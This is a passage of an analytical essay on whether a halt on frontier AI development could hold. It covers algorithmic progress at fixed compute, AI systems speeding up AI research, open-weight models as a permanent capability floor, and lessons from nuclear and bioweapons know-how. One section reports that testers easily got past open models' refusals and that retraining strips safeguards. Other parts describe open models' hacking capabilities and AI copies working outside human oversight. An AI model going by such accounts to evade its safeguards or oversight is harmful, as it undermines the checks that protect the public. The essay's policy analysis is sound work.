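If the finding is roughly right, much of what the statistical studies count as better methods is growth in compute. The team gives the example of a company that trains the same modern design every year with more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, although it has invented nothing, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A halt would immediately end the gains that depend on growing compute. At a fixed and very small budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates that efficiency rose perhaps 20-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.3-fold a year.

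The Transformer refinements that the team tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.33 in total. The team also estimated a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and at most 3 for better data. Multiplying these factors gives a rough gain of 8-fold between 2017 and 2023, or 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the small cluster from the previous section would need about 23 years to close a 2,500-fold gap, compared with seven years at the usual figure of 3-fold a year.

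But the experiments only cover methods up to 2023, before reasoning models. The paper cites an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have. Another discovery of that size would equal between six and seven years of progress at 1.4-fold a year, and developers could apply it to models they already had.

Scale can also affect whether researchers recognize a good idea. A method that would greatly improve a frontier model may look unimpressive in a small one, or even make it worse. Later researchers traced the mistaken advice of 2020 partly to the small models behind it, and the Chinchilla experiments that corrected it took about 55 times GPT-2's training compute. A strict cap on compute could have blocked those experiments but still allowed the Transformer, a far more valuable discovery whose published experiments would take one modern server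 an afternoon.

### Whether researchers would adapt

The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out two extreme possibilities. Statistical studies usually assume something like

capability = A × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T the training compute. Better methods then help equally at every scale. At the other extreme,

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Here better methods help only while A is smaller than T. If T stops growing, capability eventually stops at T², however good the methods become. According to the appendix, progress so far has favored large training runs, possibly because researchers had large runs to improve. That explanation, if correct, would undermine a halt, because a constraint that looked permanent would give researchers a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Economists call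 this directed technical change.

No one has tested how far discovery could go without large training runs, but the NanoGPT speedrun offers a hint. Participants in this public contest try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. Contestants have kept finding ways to improve these small runs, though the target is easy by modern standards and they can borrow ideas from larger experiments. Each further 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work, and two of the most active contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Barnett's omission of failed experiments could therefore be large.

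Progress would probably slow at fixed compute, but the speedrun makes a complete stop seem unlikely. Researchers would also need time to adapt, since they would have to give up projects designed for large clusters and learn which small-scale results they could trust. This adaptation therefore matters much more in a ten-year halt than in a six-month one.

### A forecast of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) looks at a milder case, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. It measures AI ability by time horizon, which is how long a software task can take a skilled person and still be completed by an AI system with 50% reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

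In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant β represents how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ the return to more experiments. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Training and experimental compute have tended to rise together, so the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

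They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrive in 2033, four years later than if past trends continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues' equation can be applied to a halt, although they did not model one. If a halt froze experimental compute at its current level, efficiency would keep improving, but ever more slowly. With β set to 1 and a starting rate of 3-fold a year, efficiency would be only about 4 times higher after three years, compared with 27 times under steady growth. A law that also cut the compute available for experiments would slow progress further.

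The result follows largely from the assumption that progress depends on experiments and that extra labor contributes nothing. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth entirely would remove about 90% of the progress if hiring continued at the same rate.

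The forecast's direct evidence comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate. That supports one half of the forecast's model, the link from compute to ability, but doesn't test whether fewer experiments would mean fewer ideas. The assumption of steady growth has also weakened. Tadepalli cites updated figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showing that the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, credits the faster pace partly to reinforcement learning, which improved models a lot while using a fraction of total training compute. If that is right, ability depends less on compute than the forecast assumes.

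### AI systems as researchers

The forecast also excludes AI systems that speed up research by themselves. As of late 2026, this exclusion is the most serious reason to doubt the forecast, because companies would still have those systems after a halt began.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the effect. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so the pace without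 it would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That estimate uses Anthropic's internal capability index. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

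Anthropic was more cautious in its public report in August, writing that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

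Google DeepMind's leadership also credits AI with some of the company's progress. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. On November 30, DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?") (2026) reported that DeepMind's new head attributed the recovery of its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. An executive's explanation is weaker evidence than METR's outside assessment.

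AI systems do worse when they have to find new methods alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which frontier models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from a record set in March 2026. They found some optimizations cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars.

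These results are more compatible than they seem, because a research team spends much of its time writing code, running experiments and tuning settings, and AI can speed up all of that without having the original idea. AI is also contributing more to harder decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that when Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on choices that come up in AI research, a model from April 2026 did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

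It is harder to say whether AI could keep accelerating research on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The best available estimate for early 2025 to mid-2026 is about 9% per point. It is based on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them four times as productive, a figure that is too high according to the paper. The 15% threshold is also rough, and the gain per point has been rising.

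Tadepalli's simulation, which holds both compute and human staff constant, is less reassuring. AI progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the runs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The process sustains itself only if a doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the amount of AI research that a given stock of chips can do. The central estimate was 1.07 doublings, just above that threshold. The most important unknown was the rate of efficiency progress, mainly in running models. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Rapid algorithmic progress could therefore undermine a halt both by reducing the compute a dangerous model needs and by letting the remaining chips do more research.

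The simulation includes the compute needed to run AI systems as researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments, so it is too pessimistic about a halt that restricts experiments. An AI system with a promising idea still has to train a model to test it, and it has no special way to predict from a small run how the method would behave in a large one.

### Limits aimed at human researchers

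A government that wanted to slow algorithmic progress could close research teams or forbid certain kinds of work. These rules depend on research needing people, who are few and take years to train. But if an AI system can do part of the work, whoever holds its weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The copies don't need to be recruited, and they don't leave for another employer or report illegal work unless built to. Running them is inference, which a training threshold does not cover. A ban on large training runs could free up chips for them.

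At present, AI models would only partly offset the loss of human researchers. Epoch AI's test suggests that people still supply most of the original ideas. METR measured AI models working alongside Anthropic's staff, so its estimate can't show how well those models would do alone. A halt in late 2026 that kept skilled people away from frontier research would probably still slow it a great deal. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If companies have already developed systems that can run a research project from start to finish when a halt begins, restrictions on people will achieve much less, and the law will also have to cover what those systems may do.

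Limits on experimental compute would hold up better because they apply equally to human and AI researchers, but they would have to be very tight. Half of the innovations in Barnett's audit could have been developed on a single server, and a capable AI researcher might need nothing larger to find similar ones.

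## What released models already put beyond recall

Some of the AI systems that could carry on this research are already public. Once a halt began, anyone with enough hardware could keep running the open-weight models that people had already downloaded. These models set a floor, a level of capability that would stay available however strictly governments enforced the halt. In early December 2026, the floor was about three months behind the best public closed models on one general index, and probably further behind on hacking. (Closed models run only on their developers' servers or those of chosen partners.)

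### The strongest open models

The strongest open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that anyone could download it from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and closed models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 on September 1.

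Ergo, the strongest American open model, scored 323. Amazon published its weights on December 1. American open models had been much weaker until October, when Meta and the start-up Reflection released new ones. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one when Meta's and Reflection's new models were excluded.

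K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, and is the same size, so reports on running K3 are a good guide to the hardware both need. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but the chips running it must hold all of that in fast memory. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models, one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips is enough.

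K3 also runs on older chips. A user reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model that 16 H200s produced about 17 tokens a second for one request and 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran it on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Featherless, which sells access to open models, found that a compressed version of 861 gigabytes still behaved like the original and fitted on eight H200s. The cluster of 16 H100s from the earlier examples would also have enough memory for that version.

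Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from January, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would keep a cluster of 16 H100s busy for 29 years. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free. But a few copies of a model can't replace a research laboratory, and running thousands of copies would take a data center that inspectors could find.

Capabilities also tend to move to cheaper hardware. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reached the level of frontier models within a year. If this continued during a halt, some of today's frontier capabilities would run on home computers, which inspectors would not check.

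### How far open models lag

Several groups have measured the lag. Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked back for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated computer networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models on a range of subjects.

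Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides the closest measure for AI research. It fits trends to METR's data on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and those tasks include some machine-learning work.

| Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 by December 3 |
| General (Epoch AI) | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
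| General (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Length of software tasks (Mozilla) | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark scores many times and counts an open model as level if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model needed the higher score, the lag would be six months instead of four.

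The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI thinks the makers of open models may tune them harder for the public tests, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low. The estimate of two or three months for K3.1 Pro could be too low for the same reason.

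Open models have caught up most in coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships in a test of building web pages, about a month after Anthropic's came out. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* found that open models' lag on a coding index had shrunk from 15 months to one or two. But the average lag across all 18 tests it examined had stayed at just under five months, because the lag had grown moderately on most of the others. The coding gains seem to be useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the programming work that companies pay Anthropic for, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

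Open models look weakest at hacking. AISI estimated that they lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but that comparison only included closed models from February 2026 and earlier. Two closed models then made unusually large gains in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with the newer models in July. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best models did so in about 20 cases.

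All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Companies have stronger models in-house, so the true lag is longer. While Anthropic holds back its new models, the measured lag can shrink even if open models get no closer to the strongest closed ones.

### Why nobody can take published weights back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, ban a user, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. AISI notes that the company permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the file and run it on a private machine. A government could order Hugging Face to remove a model and forbid businesses from using it. That would deter most companies, but it wouldn't delete existing copies, and a copy on a computer with no internet connection gives no sign that it exists.

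Licenses do little to control how released models are used. Meta's license prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that people connected to the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models.

Safeguards inside the model don't last either, since users can retrain it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such safeguards offer "little to no defense" in open models. AISI's testers met few refusals in the models they examined and easily got past those they did meet. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before publishing the weights. This should be harder to undo, because a user can't simply switch on a skill that the model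 never learned well, although further training could still teach it.

### Improving a model after its release

The floor can also rise without any new release, because people can improve a model they already have. The clearest case is K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On the company's own test of long programming jobs, the score rose from 56% to 61%. When K3's weights came out, they were 95 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. The improved version came out about three months later and was 64 days behind, so further training alone had narrowed the gap.

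Moonshot has not said how much compute this took. If it took a lot, a threshold that counted every stage of training could have prevented it. Fine-tuning a model for a single purpose takes far less compute and would fall below almost any threshold.

A model can do harder tasks without more training if it is given longer to work. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarizes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. When the model retried the tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every 5.7 months. The comparison somewhat favors the second result, because retrying only the failed tasks can't lower the score. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but open models can also be given longer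 to work.

Outsiders have made open models faster too. A company called Inferact trained a small model that drafts several tokens at once for K3 to check. For a single user on 16 of Nvidia's newest chips, this raised K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Tools such as web search and code execution also help, because the model can look things up and test its work.

A model's score at release underestimates what it could do two years into a halt. Nobody knows by how much, because developers have usually moved on to a new model long before running out of ways to improve the old one.

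### Whether open models depend on closed ones

Open developers stay close to the frontier with much less compute. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, a difference within the margin of error. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used about an eleventh of the training compute, although the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

American officials say part of the explanation is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. In September, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distillation on an "industrial scale". The Decoder thought K3's poor hacking results supported the charge against Moonshot. They might if Anthropic's safeguards had blocked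 requests about hacking, because K3 could then have learned little about it from Claude. But K3 could also have done poorly because Moonshot put less effort into training it for hacking.

Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in July talks with the US, had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes the wider American case against Chinese open models. It treats Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP" as a trade argument, and holds that customers switching to a free model are a sign of competition. That may be right about markets, but it doesn't show how much Moonshot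 copied.

If distillation is the main reason open developers keep up, a halt on frontier development would soon stop their progress too. They could keep training on the outputs of today's closed models until they caught up, but then they would have no better model to copy. A government could cut them off sooner by ending public access to the closed models, though they could still use any outputs they had saved.

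If open developers have their own ways of improving, they could keep improving past that point unless the halt bound them too. K3.1 Pro's extra training is some evidence that they can, since reinforcement learning doesn't require a stronger model to imitate. K3 also beat the American flagships at building web pages, which is hard to explain by copying alone. DeepSeek's replication of reasoning models is another reason to expect some independent progress. Most likely, open developers would slow down without closed models to learn from but would keep improving at tasks a computer can score.

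Anyone may use an open model such as K3.1 Pro to train a smaller one that runs on cheaper hardware, and no company could cut off access to the original.

### Whether cheap models catch up

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones in the long run. They compare a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with one whose spending keeps growing exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If P(C) is a model's performance after C units of effective training compute, they ask whether the difference

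P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), with b > a > 1,

shrinks to zero as the years t go by. C₀ is the starting compute, a is the yearly growth that both developers enjoy, and b includes the extra spending.

The performance gap between two developers always vanishes if performance has an upper limit, as on a test scored from 0 to 100, because both end up near the top. If there is no limit, the gap generally closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The length of task a model can complete grows faster than that, so the developer with more compute stays ahead.

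Two models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose one model gets 99% of simple steps right and a cheaper one gets 98%. On a job with 100 such steps, where a single mistake ruins the result, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. By the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. This compounding of errors may help explain why open models look nearly level on some benchmarks but fall behind in long simulated attacks.

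In the paper, the frontier developer's lasting lead depends on its spending continuing to grow. A halt would stop its compute from growing. As long as chips or algorithms kept improving, the lower-budget developer would eventually match it on every measure, whether or not the measure has an upper limit. The earlier formula for the small cluster gives the time this would take.

### Whom withholding a model delays

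Stopping further releases would slow the growth of publicly available capability, but it would delay some groups more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this delay for a laboratory that already has a dangerous model and must decide whether to publish the weights. Each group outside the laboratory obtains a good enough substitute at a rate λ per year, by building, stealing or distilling one, or by using a rival's release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's capability that publication would add for that group.

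In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers would wait an average of about 13 months to get a comparable model by other means (a rate of 0.95 per year), and ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, would wait about 17 months (a rate of 0.70). After one year, publication would add 39% of the capability for the sophisticated attackers and 50% for the defenders. It would add nearly all of it for casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Withholding the weights therefore holds back casual attackers most, and it delays defenders longer than it delays sophisticated attackers.

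In Commey's simulations, publishing wasn't always better. Each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, came out best under some assumptions. The model includes a one-time penalty because nobody can recall released weights, but the user has to supply its size. The rates are also assumed, not measured. A halt would lower them for everyone, since rivals would stop releasing new models and fewer developers could build their own. Theft would still be possible, so a halt would probably delay a well-equipped intelligence agency less than anyone else.

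### How much the floor weakens a halt

On a hopeful reading, today's open models are too weak to undo a halt. They are less capable than closed models already available to the public, and people who want a halt mostly fear systems that don't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the best closed models have led open ones by about six months for several years, which gives their developers time to warn of a danger and prepare for it. A halt would end this early warning, but defenders could still use the closed models against anyone who had only open ones, as long as the halt didn't shut the closed models down.

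Worryingly, every release may permanently raise the level of AI capability available to everyone. Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon published five leading models between late July and early December, and according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. If open models stay a few months behind closed ones, a halt that began in December 2027 would start with open models about as good as the closed ones of mid-2027. Open models can already do harm. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own in a simulation with no active defenders. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

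Both readings can be true, because the hopeful one describes what released models can do in late 2026 and the worrying one describes how that is changing. If a halt began now, released weights would matter less as weapons than as free help with research and a starting point for further training. A developer who starts from K3.1 Pro skips the most expensive stage, and a legal limit that counts only new training would miss the compute Moonshot used. The limit would have to include the compute behind the starting weights, or be much lower for anyone who builds on a published model.

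## How much know-how lies in people rather than papers

A group with the published papers, an open model and enough chips still needs people who can use them. If the papers contain nearly everything a researcher needs to know, a newcomer could take up frontier research after a few years of study. But if much of the skill has never been written down, newcomers would have to learn it by working alongside experts or rediscover it by trial and error, and it might be lost during a long halt. The best evidence comes from nuclear and biological weapons, because scholars have studied in detail how later programs tried to reproduce them.

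### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, later a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, which defense experts have long denied. The principles of the atomic bomb had been public for decades by then, but they argued that a working bomb also depends on judgment and craft that nobody has fully written down. If everyone stopped designing and making bombs for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with that skill would die without passing it on. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of it.

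Physicists at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory had the basic idea of the atomic bomb by early 1943, and Robert Oppenheimer, its director, had guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Many of the hardest problems were practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models left out some of the physics, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield was "pretty good". A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design and found it impossible. By one count, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

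Later national programs had much more to go on than Los Alamos did, but none was faster.

| Program | Help from earlier programs | Time from start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb | 4 years |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 years |
| France | No known design to copy | 5 years |
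| China | Soviet training and some design data | About 9 years |
| Iraq | Foreign equipment, software and technical literature | No test after about 15 years |

In Britain, former members of the Los Alamos team wrote a manual from memory, hoping to duplicate the American bomb without repeating all the work. Planners expected the whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons, and had changed the bomb's design. According to American officials, Pakistan received a complete design that China had already tested, but its engineers still took several years to master part of it.

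MacKenzie and Spinardi raise most of the objections themselves. Later programs had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, so the table can't show how long design alone would have taken. The interviewees had a motive to call their judgment irreplaceable, since many were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, although colleagues who favored the ban described the work the same way. Most had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and a crude bomb might need less skill. The foreign programs' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that the skill is very hard to acquire without a teacher.

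The paper claims only that tacit knowledge acts like friction, slowing a program down and giving others more time to notice it. That would still be valuable in a halt, but it is much less than making the technology disappear.

### A bomb designed from public sources

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California tested how much of a nuclear bomb's design people could work out from published knowledge alone. It gave the task to recent physics graduates with no weapons experience, who were to design a bomb for an imaginary "Nth country", the next state to go nuclear. Frank (1967) describes the rules in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*. The participants could read anything unclassified but had to avoid all contact with secret information. They had to send every technical question in writing, to prevent hints, to a committee of senior staff, which arranged computing help and supplied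 the results of imaginary experiments.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them the following March. Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took almost three years of mostly part-time work, or about three person-years in total. The team could have finished sooner with the simpler of the two known types of bomb, but chose the harder one, partly because they found it more interesting.

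The laboratory assessed their final design by calculation in April 1967 and kept the result secret. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Dobson later recalled Frank telling him that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time also described the design as workable. The Nuclear Museum treats the result as unknown and cites Livermore's own critique, in which two of the laboratory's physicists wrote that confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Censors have removed most of their reasons. Even if the physicists were right, the bomb could have missed its predicted yield and still been devastating.

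The team built nothing, and under the rules it was to assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape", which removed the machining and casting that had occupied so many people at Los Alamos. It also didn't have to make plutonium, which Livermore estimated would require a production plant costing about $60 million and employing several hundred people. Because the committee reported the outcomes of imaginary experiments, the designers never had to learn how to run real ones. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

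The experiment is therefore consistent with the history of national programs. A few able people can work out a design from published science, especially when they know that someone has already succeeded, but turning the design into a working weapon takes a large organization. The Livermore team also saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, so published knowledge got them only as far as a technology that was already twenty years old.

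### Know-how in biological weapons programs

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that biological weapons were difficult, slow and expensive to develop, even though microbes multiply by themselves and much of the science is in journals. Development rarely achieved the expected results, however much a government spent. The main obstacle was tacit knowledge, because work with living organisms depends on small details of handling, and a method that succeeds in one laboratory may fail in another.

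Bioweapons programs needed more than skilled individuals, because they had to combine the work of scientists, engineers and the military. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the American program as scientific progress and "operational failure", and the Soviet one, which continued in violation of a treaty, as "failed integration". Secrecy makes such problems worse because people who can't talk freely can't easily teach each other. A covert AI project would face the same difficulty if it had to split up its staff or cut them off from colleagues elsewhere.

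An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs extends the argument to new tools. It points out that access to technology was not the main obstacle in past biological weapons programs. Yet since the 1980s, people have predicted that one technology after another, including DNA synthesis, gene editing and now AI, would remove the need for expertise. That history is a good reason to distrust simple forecasts, but earlier tools could not answer a beginner's questions or suggest why an experiment had failed.

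### How far the weapons evidence applies to AI

AI is easier to copy than nuclear or biological weapons because every copy of a model's weights is identical, while bombs and cultures of microbes vary from batch to batch. Public training code also saves newcomers much of the work of implementing a design. AI researchers can test many ideas in a small model within hours, whereas nuclear tests were rare and expensive. Researchers should therefore be able to rebuild lost skill through trial and error much faster in AI.

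Large training runs still require know-how that engineers usually learn on the job. In 2022 Meta published the logbook from training a model with 175 billion parameters. Over about two months, its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because hardware failed or the training became unstable. The logbook records some of this know-how, but a reader would still have to recognize and fix faults that never appeared in it.

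Researchers also have to choose which ideas to test in a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry reports that many promising ideas fail in such runs. Choosing among them takes the kind of judgment that weapons designers described to MacKenzie and Spinardi. Researchers develop it by comparing their predictions with the results of large runs, and a halt would end those runs.

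### How DeepSeek reproduced reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems, and that scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview came out. After 130 days, on January 20, 2025, it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method.

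DeepSeek's method was surprisingly simple. The company took a language model it had already trained and applied reinforcement learning, using mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model's score on problems from an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8%, about level with OpenAI's o1.

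OpenAI had revealed the most useful fact by showing that the approach worked. Hiroshima had a similar effect. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority program once the bombing had shown that an atomic weapon was feasible. In DeepSeek's case, the public evidence also included the general method and some idea of how much improvement to expect.

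But DeepSeek already had experience and a strong base model, and its researchers had published their main reinforcement-learning technique seven months before o1-preview came out. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek denied having done so deliberately for R1, and OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so nobody could simply have copied it. The case shows that an experienced team can quickly reproduce an advance whose methods are unpublished, but not that any team could.

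After the R1 paper appeared, much less experienced people could reproduce part of the result. Within days, graduate students at Berkeley had used the same general method to train a small model to solve a number puzzle, for about $30. Their model was far less capable than R1, but the basic technique had been a company secret about four months earlier.

Anthropic and Google took longer, roughly a year, to match OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and almost everything else about how it was built. But the two rivals were also still acquiring the necessary chips, so secrecy may account for only part of that year.

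### What companies keep secret and how it travels

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the mixture of training data. OpenAI kept all of these secret for GPT-4, and the other leading American companies now publish little more about their best models. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers still describe their designs and training methods in detail. Even so, outsiders rarely learn exactly how a company filtered its data, which reinforcement-learning tasks it used, or which experiments failed.

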